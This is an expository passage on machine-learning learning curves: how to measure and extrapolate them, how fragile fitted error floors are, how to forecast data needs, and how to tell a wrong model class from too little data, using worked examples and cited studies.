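For one family of learners, theory gives the whole curve in numbers. Kernel regression predicts the outcome of a new case from its similarity to each training case, using a fixed similarity function called the kernel. This is equivalent to ridge regression on a fixed and often infinite list of features. Each feature has a strength $\lambda_i$, which depends on the kernel and on the distribution of the inputs, and the true function has a weight $v_i$ on each feature. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived an approximate formula for the expected test error from these two lists. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, use an equivalent form:

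$$\text{test error} \approx \frac{n}{n-\sum_i \left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\right)^2}\left[\sigma^2+\sum_i\left(\frac{\kappa}{\lambda_i+\kappa}\right)^2 v_i^2\right], \qquad \sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}+\frac{\eta}{\kappa}=n .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\eta$ is the penalty on large weights. The second equation determines $\kappa$, which acts as a threshold and falls as $n$ grows. A feature much stronger than $\kappa$ adds almost nothing to the sum in square brackets, because the learner has already fitted it, while a much weaker one adds its full $v_i^2$.

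We can check the formula on S and B with a penalty close to zero. All 50 inputs of B have strength 1, and for more than 50 examples the formula reduces to $0.25\,n/(n-50)$. This gives 0.500 at 100 examples, where the exact value is 0.505, and at 500 examples both are 0.278. In S, the 45 missing inputs have strength zero, so their 0.40 stays in the sum however large $n$ becomes. The formula reduces to $0.65\,n/(n-5)$, which is 0.684 at 100 examples, and the exact value is 0.685.

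A researcher can use the formula to tell a wrong hypothesis from too little data only if they know $\sigma^2$ and the $v_i$. But a researcher who knew that the missing inputs account for 0.40 of the variance would already know that S is wrong.

The same problem arises with real data. Bordelon and colleagues computed the strengths and the weights from 8,000 labeled MNIST images, then predicted the error of learners trained on subsets of them. The predictions matched the errors of both kernel regression and a neural network, since training a very wide network is nearly equivalent to regression with a particular kernel. But the predictions relied on the labels of images the learners had not yet received.

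Karkada and colleagues removed part of this requirement. They argue that when the inputs are roughly Gaussian, the features are close to certain polynomials of the inputs, and one can calculate the features' strengths from the covariance matrix, which records how the inputs vary together. This step needs no labels. Their predicted curves agreed well with the measured ones on several large image collections, but the approximation was worse on MNIST and on tabular data, which are further from Gaussian. A researcher studying a neuron can calculate the covariance matrix from as many sounds as she likes without an animal, but she still needs labeled examples, in her case recordings, to estimate the weights of the true function.

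### Fitting one parameter on small samples

*A Theoretical-Empirical Approach to Estimating Sample Complexity of DNNs* (Bisla, Saridena and Choromanska, 2021) combines simple assumptions about errors with measurement. It assumes that a network fits its training data perfectly, and that the probability of an error on a new case grows in proportion to the case's distance from the nearest training case, up to a radius beyond which the network is always wrong. The distance is between the network's internal representations of the two cases. Under these assumptions, the error falls roughly as $1/(rN^{1/d})$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, $r$ is the radius and $d$ is the number of dimensions that the representation actually uses.

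To find $d$, they insert a narrow layer into a trained network and look for the smallest width that doesn't noticeably reduce accuracy. That width was 2 for MNIST and 3 or 4 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They choose the radius so that the predicted curve fits the measured errors on less than half of the training data, then predict the rest of the curve. The predictions followed the measured errors closely on larger training sets, but not on the smallest ones.

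The method still needs a good deal of data. The radius ranged from 0.003 to about 17 across tasks and networks, so a value from one task can't be used for another, and the estimates of the features' distribution came from a network trained on half the data. The forecast is also sensitive to $d$. Halving the error takes eight times as many examples if $d$ is 3 and sixteen times as many if it is 4. A more serious limitation for diagnosis is that the predicted error always falls to zero as $N$ grows, so the method can't represent a curve that levels off because the model is wrong. The method also leaves out noise, which is a large part of any neural recording.

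### What the researcher would have to know

| Method | What she must know about the data |
|---|---|
| VC bounds | Whether the class contains the truth and whether the labels are noisy |
| Grouping functions by error | How many functions lie at each error level |
| Optimal rates | The constants for her particular source |
| Kernel theory | The noise variance and the true function's weight on each feature |
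| Hybrid estimate | That the error falls to zero, and part of the curve itself |

For the auditory neuron, most of these facts concern how it responds to sound, and she can learn them only by recording. Once she has enough recordings to estimate them, she can also fit her model to growing portions of the data and measure the test error directly.

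## Measuring a learning curve and extending it

A measured learning curve stops at the largest training set the researcher has. To estimate the floor, the error the learner would approach with unlimited data, she has to fit a formula to the measured points and extend it. The measurement is fairly reliable if she takes a few precautions, but the extension is much less reliable.

### Measuring the curve

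1. Keep a test set apart and use the same one at every size. A training example that reappears in the test set makes the learner look better than it is, and changing test sets would add random differences between the points. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, also required the set to be large enough to keep chance variation in the score low. For an auditory neuron, the test set should consist of whole sounds, because neighboring moments of one sound are alike.

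2. Choose training sizes in geometric steps, such as 100, 200, 400 and 800. The error usually responds to the proportional increase in data. Equal steps would therefore put most of the points at large sizes, where the curve changes least and fitting costs most. Hestness and colleagues roughly doubled the size each time, over a range of a hundredfold to a thousandfold. Viering and Loog recommend a logarithmic axis for the plot, since a linear one can hide small gains.

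3. Draw several random training sets at each size, because any one of them may be lucky or unlucky. With 100 examples, the test error of model B averages 0.505, but its standard deviation from one training set to the next is about 0.07, so a single set could easily give 0.43 or 0.58. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves, used 25 repeats per size. When the subsets come from one dataset they overlap, and near the full size they are almost identical. The scatter between repeats then understates the real uncertainty.

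4. Tune the learner's settings again at each size, using only the training data. Suppose the researcher fits B by minimizing the average squared error plus a constant times the sum of the squared weights. The best constant is 0.21 with 60 examples and falls in proportion to $1/n$. If she kept 0.21 at every size, the curve would level off at 0.280 instead of 0.250, and the difference would look like approximation error.

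5. Fit any preprocessing, such as rescaling the inputs or filling in missing values, on the training part only. If she rescales the inputs using the whole dataset, the points at small sizes benefit from data that a researcher with so few examples would not have. Yan and colleagues accept this leak when the aim is to choose quickly between learners on a complete dataset, but not when the aim is to estimate how much data is needed.

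6. Report the mean and the spread at every size, for the training error as well as the test error. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish the noise in the measured points from the uncertainty of the curve fitted through them. More repeats reduce the noise, but a small scatter at the measured sizes doesn't make the extension precise.

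A researcher who wants to know whether a particular model class is wrong has to keep that class fixed when she retunes, so she can see whether its curve levels off. Hestness and colleagues usually picked the best network size for each amount of data, which gives one long curve for a family of classes. When they instead fixed the size of a speech recognition network, its curve leveled off at around 170 hours of audio with 1.7 million weights, and at around 860 hours with 6 million.

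### Fitting a formula

The usual formula is a power law with a constant added:

$$\text{error}(n) = a + b\,n^{-c}.$$

Here $a$ is the floor, $b$ sets the scale and $c$ is the rate. Doubling the data multiplies the excess over the floor by $2^{-c}$. This cuts the excess by 50 percent if $c$ is 1, 29 percent if $c$ is 0.5, and 7 percent if $c$ is 0.1. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) gives 1/2 and 1 as the typical rates for models with finitely many dimensions.

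Once she has the three numbers, she can solve the formula for $n$ to get the sample complexity. To reach an error $e$ above the floor, she needs

$$n = \left(\frac{b}{e-a}\right)^{1/c},$$

and if $e$ is at or below $a$, no number of examples is enough. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the floor she needs $(b/\varepsilon)^{1/c}$ examples. For large $n$, the curve of B is close to $0.25 + 12.5/n$. This gives 250 examples for an error of 0.30, compared with the exact figure of 301. The estimate is too low because the exact curve has $n-51$ where the power law has $n$.

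A computer search finds the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that bring the formula closest to the measured points. Many researchers instead take logarithms and fit a straight line. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) advise against this because it exaggerates the effect of errors at small values. Their paper, *(Mis)Fitting*, surveys work on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's error to the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing used. Viering and Loog recommend leaving some measured sizes out of the fit and checking the formula against them, since a formula can overfit a few points just as a model can overfit its data.

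### Which formulas fit best

Viering and Loog's review covers the main comparisons up to about 2022:

| Formula | Result |
|---|---|
| Power law without a floor, $b\,n^{-c}$ | Best for decision trees on 12 of 14 datasets, in a study that did not try a floor |
| Power law with a floor, $a + b\,n^{-c}$ | Best overall for extrapolation in a study of decision trees and logistic regression; also preferred for machine translation, in 30 settings |
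| Exponential with a floor, $a + b\,e^{-cn}$ | Best on 64 of 121 datasets, against 13 for the power law with a floor, judged only on sizes already measured |
| Logarithm, $a - b\ln n$ | Best in one study of four datasets, but falls below zero if extended far enough |
| Four-parameter formulas, including $a + b\,(n+d)^{-c}$ | Among the best in the largest study, given enough points |

Yan and colleagues also use four-parameter formulas, because these fitted best in the earlier version of their database. The extra parameter $d$ shifts the curve sideways. B's exact curve has this form, with $d=-51$ and $c=1$, so the shifted formula can reproduce it exactly, while the three-parameter one can't. No formula fitted best in every comparison, and Viering and Loog regard the power law as no more than a good candidate.

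Many researchers use the power law from Hestness and colleagues for neural networks, with reported rates between 0.07 and 0.35. Most of their fits had no floor, because the networks grew with the data and had not yet stopped improving. At 0.0656, their rate for word-level language models, halving the error takes about 39,000 times as much data. At about 0.30, their rate for speech recognition, it takes ten times as much. These figures describe networks from 2017, and Hestness and colleagues did not compare the power law with other formulas.

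Leaving out the floor can also make the rate look lower than it is. Suppose the errors are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20 at three sample sizes, each double the last. Without a floor, the rate is 0.32 for the first doubling and 0.26 for the second. With a floor of 0.12, it is 0.58 for both. Viering and Loog cite a later study of neural networks that included a floor and obtained rates of 0.3 and 0.7.

Later work has shown how much a fitted law depends on choices that papers often leave out. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 gave a numerical scaling law but only 28 described how they fitted it. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that as the computing budget for a language model increases, its training data should grow more slowly than its size, but Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the two should grow at about the same rate.

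Li and colleagues trained language models with 12 million to 1 billion weights and repeatedly refitted the Hoffmann formula to their own results and to data from two earlier studies. The fitted law changed a lot when they used one learning rate for every model size instead of tuning it. It also changed when they dropped the models above about 100 million weights, or when they started the fit from different parameter values.

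### How fragile the floor is

The researcher can calculate the floor of a power law by hand from three sizes $n$, $2n$ and $4n$ with errors $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$. Each doubling multiplies the excess over the floor by the same factor, so $(e_2-a)^2 = (e_1-a)(e_3-a)$. Solving for $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{e_1e_3-e_2^2}{e_1+e_3-2e_2}.$$

Errors of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20 give a floor of 0.12. A change of 0.01 in the last error leads to very different answers:

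| Last error | Floor | Rate | Forecast at $8n$ | Examples needed for an error of 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.26 | 0.148 | $4.7n$ |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.173 | $6.5n$ |
| 0.21 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.195 | no number is enough |

A negative floor is impossible, since an error can't fall below zero. The floor is this sensitive because the formula's denominator is the difference between two successive improvements, here 0.06 and 0.04. A small measurement error changes that difference by a large proportion. If the last error were 0.18, the two improvements would be equal, the denominator would be zero and the formula would give no floor. A measurement error of 0.01 is well within ordinary noise. For example, an error rate of 0.20 measured on 1,000 test cases has a standard error of about 0.013.

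The forecast at $8n$ ranges from 0.148 to 0.195, a much narrower range than the floor's. Extending a curve by one doubling is therefore much safer than extending it without limit.

The estimated floor also depends on the formula. An exponential with a floor passes exactly through 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20 too, but it levels off at 0.19 instead of 0.12. Since both formulas fit exactly, these three points can't show which is right. Even measurements without noise give a slightly wrong floor if the formula isn't exact. For example, the true test errors of B at 100, 200 and 400 examples give a floor of 0.267 instead of the correct 0.25.

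Mohr and van Rijn describe the pre-exponential point, which can be found without knowing the floor. It is the smallest sample size at which multiplying the data by a fixed factor, such as two, improves the error by less than a chosen amount. For B, this is 700 examples if the researcher wants each doubling to improve the error by at least 0.01. She can use it to tell when more data is no longer worthwhile, but not how far the error still is from the floor. For example, if a curve is 0.20 above its floor and falls at a rate of 0.05, doubling the data improves the error by only 0.007.

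### Using the training error as well

The training error gives a second estimate of the floor, since it usually rises as the data grow while the test error falls. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, modeled both as power laws that approach the same floor from opposite sides:

$$\text{test error} = a + \frac{b}{n^{c}}, \qquad \text{training error} = a - \frac{b}{n^{c}}.$$

The two errors sum to $2a$ at every sample size, so their midpoint is the floor. Their difference is $2b/n^{c}$, which is a straight line on log-log axes, with a slope that gives the rate. The researcher measures both errors at several moderate sizes, plots the logarithms of their sum and difference, reads off $a$, $b$ and $c$, and extends the curves.

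Cortes and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits. For a linear classifier that separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, they fitted the lines to training sets of up to 2,560 examples, and the extended curves closely matched the errors measured at up to 15,360. They then used the method to decide whether to spend three weeks training a new network on all 60,000 examples. From training sets of three sizes, up to 12,000 examples, they predicted that its error would be less than half that of the older network. They ran the full training, and the result agreed well with the prediction.

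The midpoint is much less sensitive to noise than the three-point formula, because an error of 0.01 in the test error moves it by only 0.005. But it is the floor only if the two errors lie equally far from it. For B, the midpoint is 0.251 with 500 examples, almost exactly right, but 0.315 with 100. The formulas for the expected errors of least squares show why. With $d$ inputs, the midpoint exceeds the floor by

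$$\frac{s\,d(d+1)}{2n(n-d-1)},$$

where $s$ is the floor. This shrinks roughly as $1/n^2$, so the midpoint approaches the floor much faster than the test error does, but only once $n$ is several times $d$. For S, which has five inputs, the midpoint is already 0.651 with 100 examples, and the floor is 0.650.

With other learners, the symmetry can fail at any sample size. Viering and Loog describe results by Amari and Murata for models that predict probabilities. If the learner picks the parameters that make the training data most probable, then for large samples the training error is as far below the floor as the test error is above it. If it picks parameters at random, favoring those that agree with the data, the training error is at the floor while the test error is above it, so the midpoint overestimates the floor.

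The method fails for networks that fit their training set perfectly. Their training error is zero at every size, so the midpoint is always half the test error. If the test errors are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20, the midpoints are 0.15, 0.12 and 0.10, and they keep falling for as long as the test error does. B also has zero training error with 50 examples or fewer, because it can then match every training outcome exactly. Training error helps estimate the floor only once the learner can no longer fit every example.

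### Forecasting how much data is needed

Researchers often want to know how many more examples will bring the error down to a target. Laber, Shedden and Yang (2018), in *An imputation method for estimating the learning curve in classification problems*, found that fitting a power law to the errors from subsets of the data and extending it tends to give forecasts that are too optimistic. The fitted curve can't rise but can fall at any steepness, so noise in the measured errors lowers the predicted error on average.

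Laber and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of the data, simulate larger datasets from it, and measure the learner's error on those. In simulations that started from 50 examples, this gave useful forecasts for up to about four times as much data. The method is less useful for diagnosing a wrong model, because they generated the simulated labels from a logistic regression and then fitted a logistic regression to them, which guaranteed that the model class contained the truth. They shifted the simulated curve to match the error measured on the real data, but its shape still depended on the assumption that the model class was right.

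Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, tested forecasts of data needs on computer vision tasks. They compared four formulas: a power law, a logarithm and two other curves that flatten as the data grow. In one test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a network needed 900,000 images to reach 67 percent accuracy. When the formulas were fitted to results from up to 600,000 images, their accuracy forecasts for 900,000 images were off by only 1 to 6 percentage points, but their estimates of the number of images needed to reach 67 percent were off by 120,000 to 310,000. With only 125,000 images, the accuracy forecasts were much worse.

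Where the learning curve is nearly flat, a small error in predicted accuracy causes a large error in the estimated sample size. From the formula for $n$, a small error $\Delta$ in the predicted test error changes the estimated number of examples by a fraction of about $\Delta/[c(e-a)]$. With a rate $c$ of 0.5 and a target error 0.10 above the floor, an error of 0.01 changes the estimate by about 20 percent. With a target 0.02 above the floor, the same calculation gives 100 percent, which is too large for the approximation to hold.

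For the same reason, the formula that predicts accuracy best may not give the best estimate of how much data to collect. With 10 percent of ImageNet, an arctangent curve predicted accuracy best, with an average error of about 3 points, compared with 24 for the power law. But its estimate for the 67 percent target was about 4.5 million images, roughly five times the number needed. The other three formulas usually gave estimates that were too low. In the worst case on ImageNet, the power law's estimate was 43 percent of the images needed.

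Lucas and colleagues got much better results by collecting the data in up to five rounds and refitting the formula after each one. With the power law, they then collected at least 85 percent of the data needed on ImageNet. They also aimed slightly above the real target, by a margin they had tuned on another collection of photographs. With both changes, they collected between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum across all the tasks when using the three optimistic formulas. The margin was not safe on its own. On one task with driving scenes, using it in a single round with the power law gave an estimate of more than 24 times the data needed. In all these simulations, Lucas and colleagues read the error off a curve they had already measured, and they kept the network and the sampling method fixed.

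When only one round of data collection is possible, one suggested approach is to fit several formulas and treat the smallest and largest estimates as a range. With eight formulas, the range contained the true requirement more than 80 percent of the time in image classification, though less often on some harder tasks. The range could also be very wide. For detecting objects in driving scenes, it ran from about half the true requirement to about 30 times as much.

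Li and colleagues reviewed the wider field and found no agreement on how far beyond the measured sizes a scaling law remains accurate. Yan and colleagues note that extrapolating learning curves to choose between learners often does no better than picking the learner with the lowest error at the largest measured size. They also found that fits are far worse for curves that don't fall steadily.

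## The argument from the curve to a diagnosis

Ivanova and colleagues do not spell out the steps that lead from a learning curve to a verdict on the hypothesis. The argument needs five premises:

1. The researcher knows the floor of the curve or can extrapolate it.
2. She knows the irreducible error.
3. The learner finds a member of its class that is close to the best one.
4. The class has a fixed best member, which more data does not change.
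5. The training and test examples come from the same source.

If all five hold and the floor is clearly above the irreducible error, the hypothesis is wrong. If the curve is still falling toward the irreducible error, the model has too little data.

The conclusion follows because the estimation error shrinks toward zero as the data grow, and the optimization error is negligible by premise 3. The floor then equals the irreducible error plus the approximation error. For model S, this is 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65.

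Each premise can fail. A learning curve may flatten and then drop again, so a flat stretch may not be its floor. The irreducible error has to be estimated separately, for example from responses to repeated sounds. In a very flexible model class, a wrong assumption may increase the amount of data needed rather than raise the floor. The other two premises, about the learner and the data source, can fail even when the curve looks normal.

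### Reading training and test error together

The training error can partly replace knowledge of the floor. Suppose the learner picks the member of the class with the lowest training error, with no penalty on large weights. Its average training error can't be higher than the error of the best member, because the best member was one of the candidates. Its average test error can't be lower than that, because no member does better than the best one. The error of the best member therefore lies between the two.

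With 20 examples, for instance, S has an average training error of 0.49 and an average test error of 0.88. The curve is still falling too steeply to show where it will level off. But the training error is already above the irreducible error of 0.25, so S must be a wrong model as well as short of data.

The table lists the common readings. "High" and "low" mean above and below the irreducible error.

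| Training error | Test error | Slope of test curve | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Slightly above training error | Flat | Wrong hypothesis | Fit a richer class to the same data |
| Low | Far above training error | Falling | Too little data, though the class may also be wrong | Collect more examples and plot again |
| High | Far above training error | Falling | Both causes at once | Enlarge the class and collect more examples |
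| Close to irreducible | Close to irreducible | Flat | Neither | Record new inputs if predictions must improve |
| Similar to test error, with irreducible error unknown | Poor | Flat | Cannot tell a wrong hypothesis from noise | Estimate the noise |
| Zero at every size | High | Flat | Cannot tell | Simulate data from the model |
| Varies with the starting point of the fit | High | Any | Poor fitting | Refit from several starting points |
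| Any | High | Levels off or rises when new recordings enter | Change of source | Plot a separate curve for each source |

Feng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, used learning curves in this way on two small materials datasets. They predicted how fast polymers produce hydrogen, from 99 records, and how much ruthenium dissolves from a catalyst, from 160 records. They fitted the same combination of three tree-based learners to growing subsets, with 20 random splits into training and test records. They scored it by $R^2$, the share of the variance in the outcome that a model predicts, where zero is no better than always predicting the average. They then fitted an exponential curve to the scores to estimate the ceiling, the counterpart of the floor for a score that rises.

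For ruthenium, the estimated ceiling was −0.03, with a 90 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.08, and ten more records would add only 0.00007. Feng and colleagues concluded that the inputs and the type of model, not the number of records, limited the score. A ceiling near zero could also mean that the outcome is mostly noise, but that is unlikely here because their full method, which combines predictions from a library of twelve models, reached 0.724 on the same records, although with different inputs and a different test procedure.

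On the polymers, the simpler combination had an estimated ceiling of 0.22, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.56, and ten more records would add 0.008. Feng and colleagues concluded that more data would still help. But the full method scored 0.704 on the same records, above the whole interval, so the simpler combination was probably limited by both a wrong model and too little data.

A flat curve is harder to interpret when no model does well. *Racing to the Starting Line* (2025), a study of cross-country running, fitted three learners to data from 2023 and tested them on data from 2024. For men, the best learner's $R^2$ was 0.023 with a fifth of the data and 0.044 with all of it. The study notes that such a curve can't prove a ceiling, but that, given the curve, a modest shortage of data isn't enough to explain the low scores. The outcome may be nearly unpredictable from the 17 inputs, or all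 three learners may be unsuitable. One learner may also have had too little data, since its $R^2$ rose from −0.48 to −0.14 and had not leveled off.

### A learner that misses a better function

Least squares satisfies the third premise. With neural networks, the training procedure may settle on a poor function although a much better one exists.

Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, studied a case of this in cancer detection. They imaged 51 slices of prostate tissue from 14 patients in infrared light, at ten wavelengths that carry information about the tissue's chemistry. They then stained the same slices with the dyes that pathologists normally use and photographed them in color. After aligning the two sets of images, they cut them into 9,639 tiles and trained ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, to tell tiles with tumor from tiles without. They repeated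 this for 15 random splits of the patients:

| Images | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stained | 90.1% | 83.9% |
| Infrared | 87.6% | 76.4% |
| Infrared, converted to look stained | 89.5% | 83.2% |

Since 69 percent of the tiles contain no tumor, always answering "no tumor" would be about 69 percent accurate. The confidence intervals for the infrared and stained accuracies overlap slightly, but those for the area under the curve (AUC) do not. The AUC, which is the probability that a network gives a random tumor tile a higher score than a random tumor-free one, was 0.83 for infrared and 0.91 for stained images.

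Oh and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the infrared images lack the necessary information, by training a second network to convert them into stained-looking images. ResNet50 scored 83.2 percent on the converted images, almost as much as on real stained images. The conversion can't add missing information about the tissue, so the infrared images must contain enough to reach that score.

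Small capacity doesn't explain the failure either. When Oh and colleagues averaged each infrared image into a single spectrum, which removes all shapes and textures, and retrained the network, test accuracy fell by less than half a point. The same averaging lowered accuracy on the stained images by more than 20 points. The infrared network therefore had plenty of capacity for recognizing shapes but made almost no effective use of it. Reducing the ten wavelengths to three channels, to match a color photograph, lowered accuracy to between 68.5 and 74.3 percent.

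Oh and colleagues attribute the failure to simplicity bias, neural networks' tendency to learn the simplest useful pattern first. The average spectrum alone correctly classifies 82.6 percent of the training tiles, so training does little to make the network learn shapes. In support of this, networks trained on a single wavelength made less use of fine detail when that wavelength was more informative. Sixteen general-purpose changes to the training raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 4.0 points. A network trained to produce the stained image as well as classify the tile reached 83.2 percent from infrared input alone.

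A researcher who had only the infrared images and saw the learning curve level off near 76 percent would probably have blamed the images or the network class, and either conclusion would have been wrong.

The study does not rule out too little data. Oh and colleagues measured no learning curve, and they say that a dataset of a different size might give a different outcome. The gap between training and test accuracy was 11.2 points for infrared images and 6.2 for stained ones, as one would expect if the infrared network needed more examples. The paper also cites another study of infrared prostate images, with a label for every pixel instead of every tile, in which spatial context did improve predictions. The conversion network also had an advantage, because it was trained on pairs of infrared and stained images and the infrared classifier was not. The tumor labels came from stained images,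 which may have favored the networks trained on those images.

### Data from another source

Researchers often enlarge a dataset by adding recordings from another animal, laboratory or hospital. The learning curve then reflects more than one source, and it may flatten or rise even when the model class is right.

Suppose that a researcher has 100 examples from one neuron and adds examples from a second. Both neurons are exactly linear in the same 50 inputs, with the same noise, but their weights differ slightly, and the squared differences add up to 0.2. She fits model B to the combined data and tests it on the first neuron only. The expected test errors are:

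| Training examples | All from the first neuron | 100 from the first, the rest from the second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 200 | 0.334 | 0.401 |
| 400 | 0.286 | 0.404 |
| 800 | 0.267 | 0.421 |
| no limit | 0.250 | 0.450 |

The mixed curve stalls at about 0.40, far above the irreducible error of 0.25, as it would if B were wrong. The first 100 examples from the second neuron help because B's weights were very imprecise, and data from a similar neuron makes them more precise. Further examples mostly pull the weights toward those of the second neuron.

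De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues proved in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) that the error can fall and then rise in this way, using a classifier with a single input. They found the same pattern in neural networks trained to tell birds from cats in small photographs. Adding slightly rotated photographs to the training set steadily lowered the error on upright ones, but with rotations of 60 or 135 degrees the error first fell and then rose. Pretraining the network, randomly altering the images during training and tuning the settings did not prevent the rise.

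In another of their experiments, photographs from a different collection lowered the error steadily, but more slowly than photographs from the original collection did. Nothing looks wrong with such a curve, but a researcher who extrapolated from it would overestimate how many examples she needs from the original source.

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, predicted deaths in intensive care from the records of 12 American hospitals. For one hospital, a model trained on its own patients had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture from all the hospitals left it at 0.842, so a researcher who added the mixture would have seen a flat curve. Shen and colleagues measured similarity by how easily a classifier could tell two hospitals' patients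 apart. This measure correlated only weakly (−0.30) with the loss in accuracy from training on another hospital's data, but differences in age, race, sex and death rates did not predict the loss significantly.

Adding a second data source can also create a misleading pattern in the training data. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital dataset, then added a second dataset and tested on both. They divided the test images into four groups, with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded the lowest accuracy among the groups. This accuracy fell in 43 percent of the settings, although the added data made the training set more like the test set.

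Their explanation is that diseases are more common in some hospitals' images than in others. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8 percent of the images in one dataset and 1.3 percent in another. Networks can recognize which hospital an image came from, so they can use the hospital as a clue to the disease. In 79 percent of the settings where the worst group lost accuracy, accuracy rose in groups where this clue gives the right answer and fell in groups where it gives the wrong one.

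A researcher can avoid this kind of false floor by drawing every training subset at random from the pooled data, which keeps the proportions of the sources the same at every size. The curve then describes the mixture, which may differ from any one hospital or neuron. If she cares about one source, she should plot a curve using training and test data from that source alone.

### Controls that strengthen a verdict

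Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unknown Unknowns*, a review of wrong models in physics, that no single test is enough to detect a wrong model. They add that a test which reveals a problem rarely shows which part of the analysis caused it, and they recommend combining tests that are sensitive to different faults. Three controls are useful alongside a learning curve.

One way to tell a wrong model from too little data is to simulate data from the model itself, which physicists call a closure test. The researcher fits the model to the real data, uses the fitted function plus noise to generate outcomes for the same inputs, and repeats the whole analysis. The model class is right for the simulated data, so a poor result must come from too few examples or from the fitting procedure. With 100 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, B's test error is 0.505 on both simulated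 and real data, so too little data explains all of B's error. S's error is 0.263 on simulated data and 0.685 on real data, a gap that too little data can't explain.

This control depends on the noise estimate. If she took the noise variance from S's prediction errors, she would use 0.65 instead of 0.25. The simulated error would also be 0.685, and S would appear to be right. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues also warn that a closure test is only as reliable as the law it assumes, and that it is inadequate where the underlying physics is largely unknown. They suggest generating data under several theories to see how large a departure from a theory the model would fit without anyone noticing. In the worked example, she could simulate data from B and fit S to them.

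A second control is to fit a richer class to the same data. Any model's average test error is at least as high as the irreducible error, so if a richer model predicts well, the simple model's errors are not all noise. With 500 examples, the test error of B is 0.278 and the training error of S is 0.644. The best member of S has an error of at least 0.644, and the irreducible error is at most 0.278, so the approximation error of S is at least 0.366. The true value is 0.40. She gets this bound without extrapolating a curve or estimating the noise.

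The control is informative only when the richer class predicts better, because a richer class may predict worse only for having too few examples, as B does with 60. Viering and Loog point out that benchmarks that report a single score hide such reversals in ranking.

The third control is a second dataset on which the researcher already knows the model class works. It should resemble the first in size, noise and number of inputs. If the model fails there too, she should suspect the fitting procedure or the amount of data before the hypothesis. The stained images played this role in the infrared study, since pathologists routinely find tumors in such images. Oh and colleagues note that the infrared failure would have stayed hidden without the comparison, because 76.4 percent looks acceptable on its own.

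### Unequal errors between groups

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, applied similar reasoning to models that make more errors for one group of people than for another. They split each group's error into noise, bias and variance. They recommended collecting more examples when the groups differ mainly in variance, using another type of model when they differ in bias, and adding new features (more information about each person) when they differ in noise.

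Chen and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to each group's learning curve to estimate how much more data would help. The curves can show whether more examples would reduce the gap between the groups, but not whether the remaining gap calls for new features or another model, because the floor combines noise and bias. Chen and colleagues point out that the noise cancels when a researcher compares two models on the same data, so she can tell which model has the smaller difference in bias between the groups as long as she estimates the variance.

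Chen and colleagues tried the method on census records of 32,561 adults, predicting who earned more than \$50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8 percent of the women who did and 38.8 percent of the men, a gap of 6 points. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced this gap by 40 percent, and the fitted curves put it at about 4 points with unlimited data. The model also wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1 percent of the lower-earning men and 3.3 percent of the lower-earning women. The fitted curves put that gap at about 8 points with unlimited data, so more examples would not reduce it. Separate estimates of the noise were higher for men than for women, which suggests that part of the difference in errors comes from the available features. Among managers and executives, the model missed high-earning women more than twice as often as high-earning men. Chen and colleagues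 suggest that finer job categories could help there.

In a second case, they predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. For patients with cancer, the error rate ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across ethnic groups. Learning curves for these patients suggested that more data would not reduce the error, so Chen and colleagues recommended collecting more features, such as laboratory results. That is reasonable, but a wrong model class would also produce a flat curve. The model was a logistic regression on word frequencies, and a model that represented the notes differently might also have reduced the error.

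The third case was predicting the ratings of 13,244 book reviews from their text. The average squared error was 0.358 for books by women, which made up 18 percent of the reviews, and 0.224 for books by men. The fitted floors were 0.0013 and 0.0011, and Chen and colleagues took their near equality as a sign that noise did not cause the gap. These floors are about 200 times lower than the measured errors, so estimating them requires a very long extrapolation. In their own simulations, Chen and colleagues found it difficult to estimate the floor accurately from fitted curves. They also tested the effect of more data directly, keeping the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raising the number for women's books from a tenth of that to the same number. With equal numbers, a linear regression had a far lower error for women's books than for men's.

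## How much error no model could remove

Model S levels off at an error of 0.65, but this alone doesn't show that S is wrong. Suppose one neuron responds to 50 properties of the sound, as in the worked example, and has a noise variance of 0.25. Another responds only to the five properties that S uses, with the same weights, and has a noise variance of 0.65. S is wrong for the first neuron and exactly right for the second. But its expected training and test errors are the same for both at every sample size, because they depend only on the number of inputs S uses, the number of examples and the error of the best member, which is 0.65 for both neurons.

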